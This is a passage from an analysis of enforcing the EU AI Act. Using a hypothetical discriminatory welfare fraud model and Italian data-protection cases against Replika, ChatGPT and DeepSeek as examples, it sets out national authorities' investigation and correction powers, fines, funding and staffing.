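The authority may also hear about the problem from the software company, because providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. A discriminatory fraud score could count as one, since the term includes breaches of fundamental rights rules. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Once the authority receives the report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures.

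In the benefits case such a report is unlikely. The company never meets the claimants, and an agency that denies discriminating, as Försäkringskassan did, will not think it has an incident to report. The Act may also leave a gap, because the reporting duty covers systems "placed on the Union market", which the Act defines in terms of commercial supply. If the agency had built the model for its own use, it could argue that the duty did not apply. A national law could close this gap by requiring public agencies to report incidents with any high-risk system they use.

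### Opening a case without a complaint

The authority could still have acted if the charity had stayed silent. Market surveillance authorities may start investigations on their own initiative, and the text on EUR-Lex requires them to carry out checks on an adequate scale even without complaints. When choosing what to check, they must consider the likely hazards, the organisation's record and information from other sources, including the media. Without this power, an authority would depend on complaints, and people rarely complain about a system they do not know about.

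The EU database of high-risk systems should help, because public agencies have to register the high-risk systems they use and most entries are public. An official could search it for welfare models and compare the results with the government's purchasing records. If the company has not registered the model, the authority can order it to do so, and can restrict or withdraw the model if the company still does not comply.

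The company will probably argue first that the model is not high-risk, because it only chooses which files a human investigator opens. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A fraud score comes before such a decision, which gives the argument some support. But the authority has a good reply, because the entry on credit scoring expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud and the entry on public benefits does not.

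Article 80 lets the authority examine a provider's claim that a system on the high-risk list is exempt. If the claim is wrong, the authority can order the provider to comply, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid its duties. The article is less helpful if the provider denies that its system is on the list at all, because the authority would then have to rely on its general powers. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so someone must be able to overrule the provider's classification. Otherwise a provider could avoid those duties by classifying its system as not high-risk.

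### Demanding documents and entering premises

The authority can demand documents, technical specifications and data from both the company and the agency, in any format and wherever they are stored. The agency therefore cannot refuse on the grounds that the files are on a foreign server. If the company that supplies the agency holds them, the authority can request them from the company directly.

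The technical documentation of a high-risk system must cover much that the charity would want to know, including what the system optimises for, where the training data came from and how accurate the system is for specific groups of people. It must also include dated and signed test reports and the measures the provider used to detect discriminatory effects. If the company never compared error rates for migrant parents and other parents, the authority can probably find that out in an afternoon.

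The agency's own records are just as important. The company knows how the model scored people in tests, but only the agency knows whom it investigated, how long it withheld their money and what it found. The authority should ask for these case records and the instructions to investigators at the start.

Inspectors may also visit without notice, which lets them watch how investigators use the score. The agency may have assured the authority that a human makes every decision, but that assurance means little if its investigators spend two minutes on each file and nearly always follow the model. Article 74 lets inspectors carry out such checks remotely where appropriate.

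The rule on premises comes from product law and fits public agencies badly. It covers places that an operator uses for its "trade, business, craft or profession", and a welfare agency may argue that it has none of these. National law should therefore expressly include public offices. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own systems, the documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

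The agency may also switch off the model as soon as the authority contacts it. IMY closed its Swedish case for this reason. Under the AI Act, an authority can still fine an infringement after it has ended, so national law should make clear that stopping the system does not end the investigation. It should also let the authority order an agency to keep the model, its logs and its case records. The amended Act gives the AI Office this power for the systems it supervises, but does not expressly include it in the list of powers for national authorities.

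### Data, source code and tests

The authority has to test the model to find out how it treats people in practice, because documents only show what the company intended and tested. Article 74 gives the authority full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as it needs them for its work. The company may have to provide this access through an API, an interface that lets the authority's computers query the company's. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, inspectors may also buy product samples under a cover identity and take them apart. That works for a talking toy or an app, but a benefits agency's fraud model isn't sold to the public, so the authority needs a working copy or remote access.

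A useful first test compares how often the model flags people from different groups who did nothing wrong. Suppose the authority has the records of 1,000 migrant parents and 1,000 other parents, all with correct claims. If the model flags 120 of the migrants and 40 of the others, innocent migrants are three times as likely as other innocent parents to face an investigation.

It is hard to know which claims were correct, because the agency mostly investigated people with high scores. A fair test needs a random sample of claims, and the agency may never have checked one. Notified bodies, which certify some systems before sale, can require a provider to carry out further tests. The list of powers for market surveillance authorities does not expressly include this power, so a national law should let the authority order a random check. The law should also give the authority a legal basis for using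 sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which it needs to look for the discrimination that the charity suspects.

Source code is the most disputed item. An authority may see it only after a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Tests and checks using the provider's data and documentation must also have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

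Companies defend these conditions because a leak could hand years of work to a competitor. A welfare agency might add that fraudsters could learn how to avoid detection. These are good reasons for careful handling but weaker reasons for refusing access. Article 78 already obliges authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary, keep them secure and delete them once they are no longer needed. The Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check. It ruled that a company invoking trade secrets against someone who wants an automated decision explained must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests.

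The second condition could cause long delays, because a company can always propose one more test. In its first letter, the authority should set a date after which it will treat the tests as insufficient. Officials can then read the code on the company's premises or in a secure room, so that no copy leaves the building.

The argument over source code can distract from access to a machine-learning model's *parameters*, which is more useful. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and they contain what the model learned about migrant mothers. The code often shows only how a computer trains and runs the model. Notified bodies can get access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 does not mention parameters for market surveillance authorities. These authorities could argue that the power to inspect and reverse-engineer samples covers parameters, but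 a national law should settle the matter.

Without these powers, the authority would have to take the agency's description of the model on trust.

### Correcting, suspending or withdrawing the system

If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system against all the requirements of the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company or agency to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company or agency does not take adequate action by then, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

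The authority normally has to hear the other side before it gives the order, and must allow at least ten working days for this. The agency could therefore keep using the model for about five weeks after the authority finishes its evaluation, which may itself take months, and a family could be without its benefit all that time.

In urgent cases, an authority can act without first hearing the operator, as long as it hears the operator soon afterwards and reviews its decision. It must also ensure that a system with a serious risk leaves the market if nothing else removes the risk. However, the ordinary procedure does not expressly allow an authority to suspend a system during the evaluation. The Act does allow authorities to suspend tests in real-world conditions, so a company's trial with 200 claimants would be easier to stop than an agency's finished model with 200,000. A national law could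 add an interim suspension that a court can review at once and that expires after, say, three months unless the authority renews it.

Article 82 matters if one authority is to serve both the AI Act and the human rights treaty, because it covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger fundamental rights. After consulting the relevant rights bodies, the authority can require measures to remove the danger. For example, it can intervene if the agency uses a compliant fraud model only in districts where many migrants live.

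Some of the Act's terms again assume that the system is a product on sale. The Act defines a recall as returning a system to its provider, or disabling it, once it has been made available to deployers. An agency that built its own model could argue that there is nothing to recall. The authority could answer that it may require any appropriate corrective action, which under the Market Surveillance Regulation includes making a product inoperable. It would be simpler if national law let the authority order a public agency to stop using a system.

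Without a binding power of this kind, the authority could only criticise the model, as Sweden's social insurance inspectorate did, and the case would end there.

Even a successful order does not restore the mother's payments, because the market surveillance authority decides only about the system. She still has to challenge the agency's decision through an ordinary appeal. Article 86 gives her a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects her. The agency might argue that selecting someone for investigation is not a decision. That argument seems weak if the agency also stopped her payments, but a national law could remove the doubt by covering selection for investigation.

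### Fines, and who pays them

Article 99 sets ceilings for fines, and member states write the detailed rules.

| Breach | Ceiling for most companies |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

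The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. If the software company has a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine for a badly tested model is €60 million. If it is a small firm with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum is €1.2 million. Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to companies somewhat above the limit for medium-sized firms, except where they break a ban.

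When setting a fine, the authority must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the breach was deliberate and how well the company cooperated. It must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. In some countries a court imposes the fine, which the Act allows if the effect is equivalent.

The €15 million category omits two duties that matter in the benefits case: a public agency's duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the duty to explain decisions under Article 86. States must still set penalties for breaches of these duties, but they choose the amounts. They should also consider a daily penalty for operators who ignore an order. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, but the Act leaves open whether national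 authorities can do the same.

Each state also decides how far its authority may fine public bodies. Under data protection law, Sweden allows fines of up to 10 million kronor against public authorities, while Germany generally exempts them. The AI Act lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for using a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches.

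Fining a public agency forces its head to explain the loss to the ministry and to parliament, which a reprimand may not. It also avoids the odd result that a private insurer pays for using a discriminatory model while a welfare agency with the same model pays nothing. The usual objection is that such a fine only moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another, and may leave less for claimants. This is a good argument against very large fines but not against modest ones. If a state still exempts its agencies from fines, its supervisory authority will depend much more on orders that a court can enforce.

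### Publishing the result

The fraud model may have harmed thousands of parents, and only a few of them know the charity. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires authorities to be highly transparent and to publish what they consider relevant to protect "end users", while respecting trade secrets and personal data. If an authority has to withdraw a system itself, it must also ensure that the public hears about it.

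In product law, an end user is someone who uses the product, which in the benefits case means the agency's investigator, not the mother. A careful authority will interpret the term broadly, but national law should let it inform the people a system has affected, or make the agency write to them. Otherwise the agency can replace the model without telling the parents, and most of them will never learn that they may have grounds to reopen their cases.

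### What happened in Italy

No national authority appears to have published a fine or a withdrawal order under the AI Act yet. The best evidence on enforcement powers comes from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which has acted against three chatbots under the GDPR. The GDPR lets an authority restrict or ban the use of personal data, which can take an AI service offline.

Replika is an app from the US company Luka in which users create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. Garante Privacy opened its case on its own initiative, after press reports and some preliminary checks, and blocked the app in February 2023. More than two years later it fined Luka €5 million. According to Garante Privacy's *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025, when the block began Luka had not identified a legal basis for using personal data and had no way to check users' ages, although it claimed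 to exclude minors. The age checks it introduced later were still deficient. The Garante ordered Luka to comply and opened a separate inquiry into how it had trained the model. Luka challenged the fine in court.

The ChatGPT case also began with press reports, about a software bug on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). Ten days later, the president of the Garante temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data (Chiara, 2025). On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to conditions that included an information campaign in the Italian media.

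In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before training its models on personal data, and had given users too little information. OpenAI had also failed to check users' ages and to run the campaign. The Garante therefore ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

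On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining any of these findings, ruling that the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU office in one country deals mainly with that country's authority when its data use crosses borders. OpenAI had no recognised office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an office.

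The Garante had sent the file on continuing breaches to Ireland, but argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first one has already reached a final decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a further reason. If jurisdiction depended on the type of breach, an authority would have to examine the substance of a case before it knew whether it had jurisdiction.

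That reasoning is persuasive, but it lets a company change its supervisor in the middle of a case by opening an office elsewhere. The Garante could have avoided the problem by deciding the case in the almost eleven months between the bug and February 2024. After the judgment, it said it needed to read the court's reasons before considering an appeal. It also took the decision off its website, where Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now contains only a notice about the judgment.

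The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary written just after the judgment, notes that within weeks of the ban OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and introduced age checks. It also describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. Other authorities had opened cases on ChatGPT in 2023, but none had published a final decision by March 2026.

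The third case concerns companies that did not accept that the authority had any power over them. On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. One day later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned them with immediate effect from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante noted in the order that the website still worked and that existing users could still log in.

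DeepSeek obeyed only in part. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that the website and already installed apps continued to work. The Garante's ban was still in place in March 2026. Enforcing an order against a company with no office or staff in the country requires help from someone else, such as an internet provider. As a last resort against a serious risk, the Market Surveillance Regulation lets an authority require a website to remove content about a product or display a warning. If the website does not comply, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access.

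Another Italian authority got further with DeepSeek by negotiating. The competition authority, which also protects consumers, objected that the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. In December 2025 it closed the case by accepting DeepSeek's commitments to improve the warnings, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The results are hard to compare because the Garante had demanded much more. Still, the power to make a company's commitments binding takes few resources to use and can save years of litigation. The AI Office has this power, and national authorities should have it too, provided that they publish the commitments and can reopen the case if the company breaks them.

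### Banning a type of use

Each of these powers applies to a single system or company. If the authority stops the fraud model in the example, a second agency can buy a similar model from another supplier, and the authority has to start again. Some people therefore want authorities to be able to ban a type of use, such as fraud scoring based on nationality or neighbourhood.

Financial supervisors in the EU already have a comparable power. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority temporarily banned the sale of binary options, a form of betting on prices, to ordinary investors, and many national supervisors later adopted permanent bans. The supervisors did not have to prove that each seller had broken the rules, so the bans were quick to impose and applied equally to competitors.

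Under the AI Act, lawmakers decide whether to ban a whole category of AI use. The Act has its own list of banned practices, and the European Commission must consider once a year whether the list needs to change. A national authority that banned all fraud scoring in welfare would take a political question away from parliament. It would also risk a conflict with EU law, because the Act allows such systems under strict conditions.

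A ban is easier to impose on public agencies. A state does not have to use a technology just because the AI Act permits it, so parliament or the government can tell its own agencies to stop. The authority would publish its findings from several cases and recommend a ban, and the government could be required to reply within a fixed time. In urgent cases, the authority could also suspend every public system that uses the same faulty model, which would still be a decision about evidence rather than policy.

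### Safeguards for those under investigation

An authority with all these powers can ruin a small company by mistake or stop a useful system on weak evidence. EU law therefore requires authorities to act proportionately, give the exact grounds for every order and tell the operator how to challenge it. Under the AI Act, fines also require due process and an effective remedy in court.

In an urgent case, an authority can depart far from the normal procedure. The Garante, for example, issued its DeepSeek order two days after its first questions. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority acting this quickly would have to hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the order promptly. This seems fair, because the company has to wait for its hearing only when delaying the order would harm other people.

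Searches need more care than requests for documents. A state may require a judge's approval before inspectors enter premises, which protects the operator but can delay the search and remove the element of surprise. Having a judge on call would largely solve this problem. Courts can move fast in AI cases. In August 2024, the Irish data protection authority made an urgent application to the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot on Europeans' posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently. Individual employees need protection too. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that people may refuse to give a financial supervisor answers that would establish their liability for an offence with punitive penalties. A data scientist at an agency under inspection should have the same right, but the agency should still have to hand over its files.

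Most disputes about safeguards will probably concern fines. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million data protection fine against Amazon. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. An authority can reduce the risk of annulment by having lawyers who did not work on the investigation review the draft decision, including whether the authority has jurisdiction.

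Courts also have to decide whether a company must pay a fine while it appeals. In the ChatGPT case, the Tribunale di Roma suspended the €15 million fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. OpenAI did not have to pay a fine that the court later annulled, and the state would have received its money if OpenAI had lost. But when a court suspends an order to stop using a system, no guarantee can compensate a family for months without benefits. National law should let such orders take effect at once, unless the court finds that the operator would suffer serious harm and that the people affected would remain safe in the meantime.

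## Paying for the authority and staffing it

Every step in the benefits case takes staff time, so an authority with ten people and a hundred such cases will leave most of its powers unused.

### What Article 70 asks for

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. The authorities must have enough staff "permanently available" with expertise in AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Hardly anyone has all of this expertise, so even a small country needs a team. Because the staff must be permanently available, it is also hard to justify an authority that employs only a couple of lawyers and relies on consultants for the rest.

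The article sets no minimum number of posts. States must reassess their needs every year and update them if necessary. Under paragraph 6 (European Commission, *Article 70*), they also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025, and must do so every two years after that, on their authorities' money and staff and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the information to the European AI Board, which may make recommendations. The Board consists of one representative per member state and has only advisory and coordinating tasks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

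Governments therefore assess their own spending and then discuss it with other governments. When the first reports were due, most states had not named their authorities. The next are due on 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for AI systems used in hiring, policing and welfare begin. That leaves too little time to recruit and train staff before the duties start.

A national law could improve on this at almost no cost by requiring the authority to publish each year how much funding it estimates it needs and how much it received. Parliament would then see any shortfall without having to ask.

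### Four sources of money

Most regulators live on one or more of four sources of income. The table gives a real example of each.

| Source | Example | Stability | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General budget | Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for its AI work | Depends on each year's budget | Weak if ministers set the amount alone | No reason to favour fines or paying customers |
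| Levy on supervised companies | BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor | High, as long as the sector exists | Strong towards the finance ministry, weaker towards the industry | May avoid costly work that the payers dislike |
| Fees for services | European Medicines Agency | Follows the number of applications | Depends on a few large applicants | May treat applicants as customers |
| Retained fines | Italy's Garante, in part | Low, because courts can annul fines | Strong towards ministers | Favours large fines over orders and advice |

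The general budget is the simplest source of funding and the only one that easily covers the supervision of public agencies. But the authority has to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year, and a government that dislikes an investigation can cut its budget.

BaFin's money comes from the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises, and the German AI law applies the same funding rules to its new costs. A bank therefore helps pay for the supervision of its credit model, while taxpayers pay for the supervision of a recruitment company's software.

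A general AI levy would be harder to design, because nobody has a complete list of the companies that develop or use AI, whereas BaFin knows which banks it supervises. A state could charge every provider that registers a high-risk system in the EU database, but this would give companies one more reason to claim that their systems are not high-risk. Providers that classified their systems honestly would then pay for the supervision of those that did not.

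Fees work well for medicines because companies need authorisation before they can sell them. The European Medicines Agency gets about 90% of its income from fees. Most high-risk AI systems reach the market without official approval, so an AI authority has few services to charge for. It could charge organisations that apply to become notified bodies, but it generally can't charge small companies for using the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. A fee for complaints would mainly deter people like the Swedish parents.

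Italian law reserves half of the yearly proceeds from data protection fines for the Garante's inspections, public information and related work. The annulled €15 million fine against OpenAI shows how uncertain this income is. Keeping fines also gives an authority a reason to pursue rich companies first and, in countries that exempt public agencies from fines, to pursue those agencies last. The United Kingdom is more cautious, letting its data protection regulator keep up to £7.5 million a year from penalties, but only to cover agreed litigation costs.

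An AI authority that supervises the state itself is probably best funded from a general budget that parliament sets for several years at a time. Sector regulators that already collect levies can use them for their AI work. Fines should go to the treasury, perhaps with a capped fund for court cases on the British model, so that a company with many lawyers cannot exhaust the authority's budget.

### Germany's 45 posts

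The German figures are unusually detailed, and they shrank a great deal before the law took effect. An early draft estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needed 99.7 posts for specialist work alone. BVDW's *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2025), a digital industry association's statement from October 2025, mentioned plans for 129 posts by 2027. BMDS (2025), the digital ministry's draft of September 2025, had only a placeholder in the budget section because the ministries were still negotiating.

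The bill the government sent to the Bundesrat in February 2026 gave the agency 43 posts, a third of the earlier total. Of these, 33.2 were for specialist work and 9.8 for support. The agency's tasks do not seem to have shrunk by close to two-thirds, so the negotiations probably explain part of the cut.

The Bundestag then added tasks, including a committee of federal and state authorities and a national register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), the budget committee's report on the bill, added two posts for this work. The table shows the final estimates for five federal bodies, excluding one-off costs.

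| Body | Posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 45 | €13.1 million |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | €2.5 million |
| ZITiS, the central IT office for security authorities | 8 | €1.5 million |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0 million |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | €1.0 million |

About half of the Bundesnetzagentur's €13.1 million is for staff and offices. The other half pays mainly for IT, the regulatory sandbox and a connection to the EU database. The agency also needs €7 million in one-off spending.

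The committee estimates that the law costs the public administration €49.4 million a year, of which the states and municipalities pay €33.1 million. The states' market surveillance alone takes about 275,000 hours a year, or some 170 full-time posts, spread across many offices that until now checked machines or electrical goods. These numbers are extrapolated from the states that took part in a survey.

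The government estimated the workload for each task in minutes, and the bill's total for the Bundesnetzagentur comes to about 68,750 hours. Market surveillance takes 28,480 of these, complaints 9,216, and tests of high-risk systems 9,200. The sandbox and other support for innovation take 8,400 hours, and proceedings for fines take 2,656, which is less than two people's working time. The officials making the estimates had no comparable earlier work to go by, and the government admits that it may have to adjust the numbers later.

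None of this provided any staff. Schäfer and colleagues left the funding details to later budget rounds. On 26 August 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, the news service Tagesspiegel Background published *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*. In it, Moraht (2026) reported that the government planned no further posts in the agency's services and platforms area. Moraht called the gap between the posts and the calculated need huge. The area must also enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products.

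Unless the government changes its plans, the Bundesnetzagentur will have to take people for its AI work from other duties. On 1 January 2026 it had the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff, out of 3,033, for the DSA and the AI Act together, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026), a government answer to a parliamentary question. The AI duties alone need more people than that. The outlook for 2027 is no better, since in November the coalition parties tightened the targets for cutting posts across the federal administration, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026).

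### Spain, France and the EU

Spain set aside about €5 million to found AESIA, which was to start with about 40 staff. That is close to the German estimate of 45 posts, though Spain has only about 60 percent of Germany's population. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, is to supervise 15 areas of AI use. It had roughly 300 staff and a budget of under €30 million in 2024, but those staff also handle all other data protection work, from shop cameras to hospital records.

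In July 2026, days before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, its unit for evaluating the most advanced ones had 36 staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, noted that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. It can also seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which does similar technical work without a regulator's powers, has had £66 million a year in funding. The EU unit's 36 staff will struggle to examine several companies' newest models at once, especially when an incident requires an urgent investigation.

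These bodies do different amounts of work, so comparing their headcounts is a poor way to judge which of them is adequately staffed. An authority with 40 people that shares the work with seven other regulators may be better equipped than one with 80 people and no partners.

### When duties grow faster than staff

Data protection authorities have already had trouble with funding and staffing. For *GDPR in Practice* (2024), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed 70 people who worked at these authorities in all 27 member states. Many described a shortage of staff, money and technical experts. The authorities must handle complaints, many of them trivial, and this took up so much time that they had too little left for investigations they wanted to start themselves.

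A regulator's staff have an interest in saying that it needs more money, so the interviews alone do not prove a shortage. But the CNIL's figures also suggest one. Complaints more than doubled from 8,360 in 2017, the last full year before the GDPR applied, to 17,772 in 2024, while its staff grew by about half.

This pattern is particularly harmful with AI because people like the Swedish parents seldom know they have anything to complain about. If complaints crowd out its own inspections, the authority will mostly serve people who already know a system has treated them badly.

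The Bundesnetzagentur's work on online platforms is rising similarly. Its DSA complaints portal received 884 reports in 2024, an incomplete first year, and more than 2,000 in 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). By February 2026 the agency had not imposed any penalties under the DSA. Possible reasons include a lack of staff, the European Commission's role in supervising the largest platforms, and the tendency of new authorities to try persuasion first.

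An authority can also gain new duties without a rise in complaints. The cover of *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde), lists five fields of work: data protection, freedom of information, AI, political advertising and platform work. Each field needs specialists in a different law. A parliament that gives an authority a new field should therefore vote on the posts it requires in the same bill.

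### An illustrative staffing estimate

A government can make a first estimate of the authority's staffing needs based on four kinds of work. The numbers below are assumptions for a hypothetical authority in a medium-sized country.

| Work | Cases a year | Hours per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Investigations | 30 | 600 | 18,000 |
| Technical tests | 12 | 800 | 9,600 |
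| Guidance | – | – | 6,000 |
| Total | | | 41,600 |

If each caseworker has 1,500 hours a year for casework after holidays, illness and training, the authority needs about 28 caseworkers. Adding 25 percent for management and support brings the total to 35 posts. At €110,000 a post, they cost about €3.8 million a year, excluding computing and testing.

With 60 investigations instead of 30, the total rises to 59,600 hours and the authority needs about 50 posts, at a cost of roughly €5.5 million. Doubling the investigations increases the staff by 15 posts, or less than half, because the other work stays the same.

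The German figures allow a rough check. In the final estimate, direct staff costs are about €110,000 per specialist post. With offices, equipment and overheads included, the cost is about €147,000 for each of the 45 posts. At that rate, the hypothetical authority's 35 posts would cost €5.1 million. The German government also assumes 1,600 hours per post, slightly more optimistic than 1,500.

The number of complaints is the least certain figure. The German bill sets aside enough time for about 460 complaints at 20 hours each. If AI attracted as many complaints as online platforms did in 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur would have less than five hours for each. That may be enough to forward a complaint to the right authority, but not to find out whether it is justified.

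The hypothetical authority would need 61 posts instead of 35 if it had to handle 2,000 complaints at 20 hours each. It would need only 36 if trained staff could sort out the simple ones quickly and bring the average down to five hours. The rules on which complaints an authority must examine in full therefore affect its budget more than almost anything else.

By the same arithmetic, if the government refuses to add posts, the authority has to give up other work. Suppose complaints rise from 400 to 1,000, each still takes 20 hours, and the authority cannot legally set any aside. If the extra 12,000 hours come from investigations, the authority can carry out 10 a year instead of 30.

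### Competing with industry for people

An authority may have money for posts and still be unable to fill them. BVDW doubted that the Bundesnetzagentur could find 129 people, given the shortage of AI specialists, and warned that the shortage would worsen if several authorities built up the same skills in parallel. The association also has other reasons to prefer fewer authorities, but the warning is plausible. Germany's digital ministry had 109 vacant posts on 30 April 2026, a year after it was founded, and employed about 550 people, according to osna.fm's *Over 100 Vacancies Plague newly Established Digital Ministry*.

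Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times a senior official's salary, and a public authority cannot match that. It can offer a special pay scale for a few technical posts, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000. But higher pay for a few people may annoy their colleagues. Some of the people hired this way will still leave after two years, taking valuable knowledge of how the authority works.

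Most of the work does not require a leading researcher. To compare the error rates of a benefits agency's model for different groups, an authority needs a good statistician and someone who understands the agency's records. It can find such people in statistical offices, universities, hospitals and banks. Many of them care about job security, reasonable hours and the chance to work on cases that affect thousands of families.

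An authority can also retrain people who already know how to inspect. According to Kilian (2026), a statement for the Bundestag's hearing on the bill, BaFin already has experience validating AI components in banks' credit-risk models. It will have to adapt that practice to the AI Act. Retraining takes inspectors away from their work, so the first year's budget should include more people than that year's cases require.

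### Shared laboratories and outside experts

Twelve technical tests a year hardly justify a laboratory in every small country, let alone in every sector regulator. A country's authorities could share a testing team, secure computers and a library of test software. The AI Act also provides for EU testing support structures, which can give market surveillance authorities independent technical advice.

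Sharing engineers saves money but causes delays when, for example, the medicines agency and the welfare supervisor need the same three people at once. A delay may hurt a family without benefits more than a hospital with a spare scanner, so the agreement between the authorities should put urgent cases first and reserve some of the engineers' time for each authority. The borrowing authority also needs at least one person who understands the tests well enough to judge the results, because it may have to defend them in court.

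The owner of a shared laboratory can also have a conflict of interest. The Bundesnetzagentur may call on ZITiS, which is to run a unit with eight posts for assessing algorithms. The same unit advises security authorities on their AI systems. If the independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur used the unit to test a Federal Police system, the testers might have already advised the police on that system. The chamber should be able to send such cases to a university or to another country's authority.

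Outside experts are most useful for rare questions, such as whether an AI tool recognises skin cancer equally well on dark and light skin. In the bill it sent to the Bundesrat, the German government accepted that the coordination and competence centre would need them at first, because the centre's staff would have broad knowledge but often lack the necessary specialisation. The government expects the centre to need fewer outside experts as its staff learn.

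At EU level, a scientific panel of independent experts advises on the AI Act, and the European Parliamentary Research Service describes its purpose as centralising expertise. National authorities may also consult its members, but may have to pay them. The Bundesnetzagentur also has a standing group of academics, to which it appointed the business informatics professor Jan Krämer in February 2026 (University of Passau (2026)). Such a group can discuss the agency's general approach to digital markets, but it cannot replace an expert who spends three weeks with one model and then explains the results to a judge.

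An authority that relies heavily on outside experts may face conflicts of interest, and it may also learn little itself. It can reduce the second risk by pairing each expert with an official who helps carry out the test and keeps the code, so that the authority can run the next test alone.

### AI tools in the authority's own work

In its answer to parliament, the German federal government said the Bundesnetzagentur would still do its job effectively on a smaller budget by setting clear priorities, improving procedures and using AI and digital tools. Some of this is realistic, since language models can translate a complaint, find the relevant passages in 2,000 pages of documentation and write much of the code for a test. In the illustrative estimate, halving the time for each technical test would save 4,800 hours a year, or about four posts.

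The savings are less certain in other parts of the work. Court hearings and visits to benefits offices take as long as before. Companies and their lawyers can use the same tools to send the authority longer replies. Complaints may also multiply once people can write them in a minute with a chatbot.

The authority also has to protect its files. If officials paste a provider's trade secrets or a family's benefit records into a commercial chatbot, they may breach the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The chatbot may also belong to a company the authority is investigating. The authority can avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own computers, although it then needs staff to maintain it.

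Errors are more dangerous in decisions than in searches. If a model invents a passage from a company's test report and the authority quotes it in an order, a court may annul the order and the agency can go on using its system. An official should therefore check every quotation and calculation against the file.

Sorting complaints by machine needs even more care. A tool could learn to give low priority to short letters in poor German or Swedish, many of which would come from migrant families the authority is supposed to protect. Officials can check for this by reading a random sample of the low-priority complaints every month and comparing their own ranking with the tool's.

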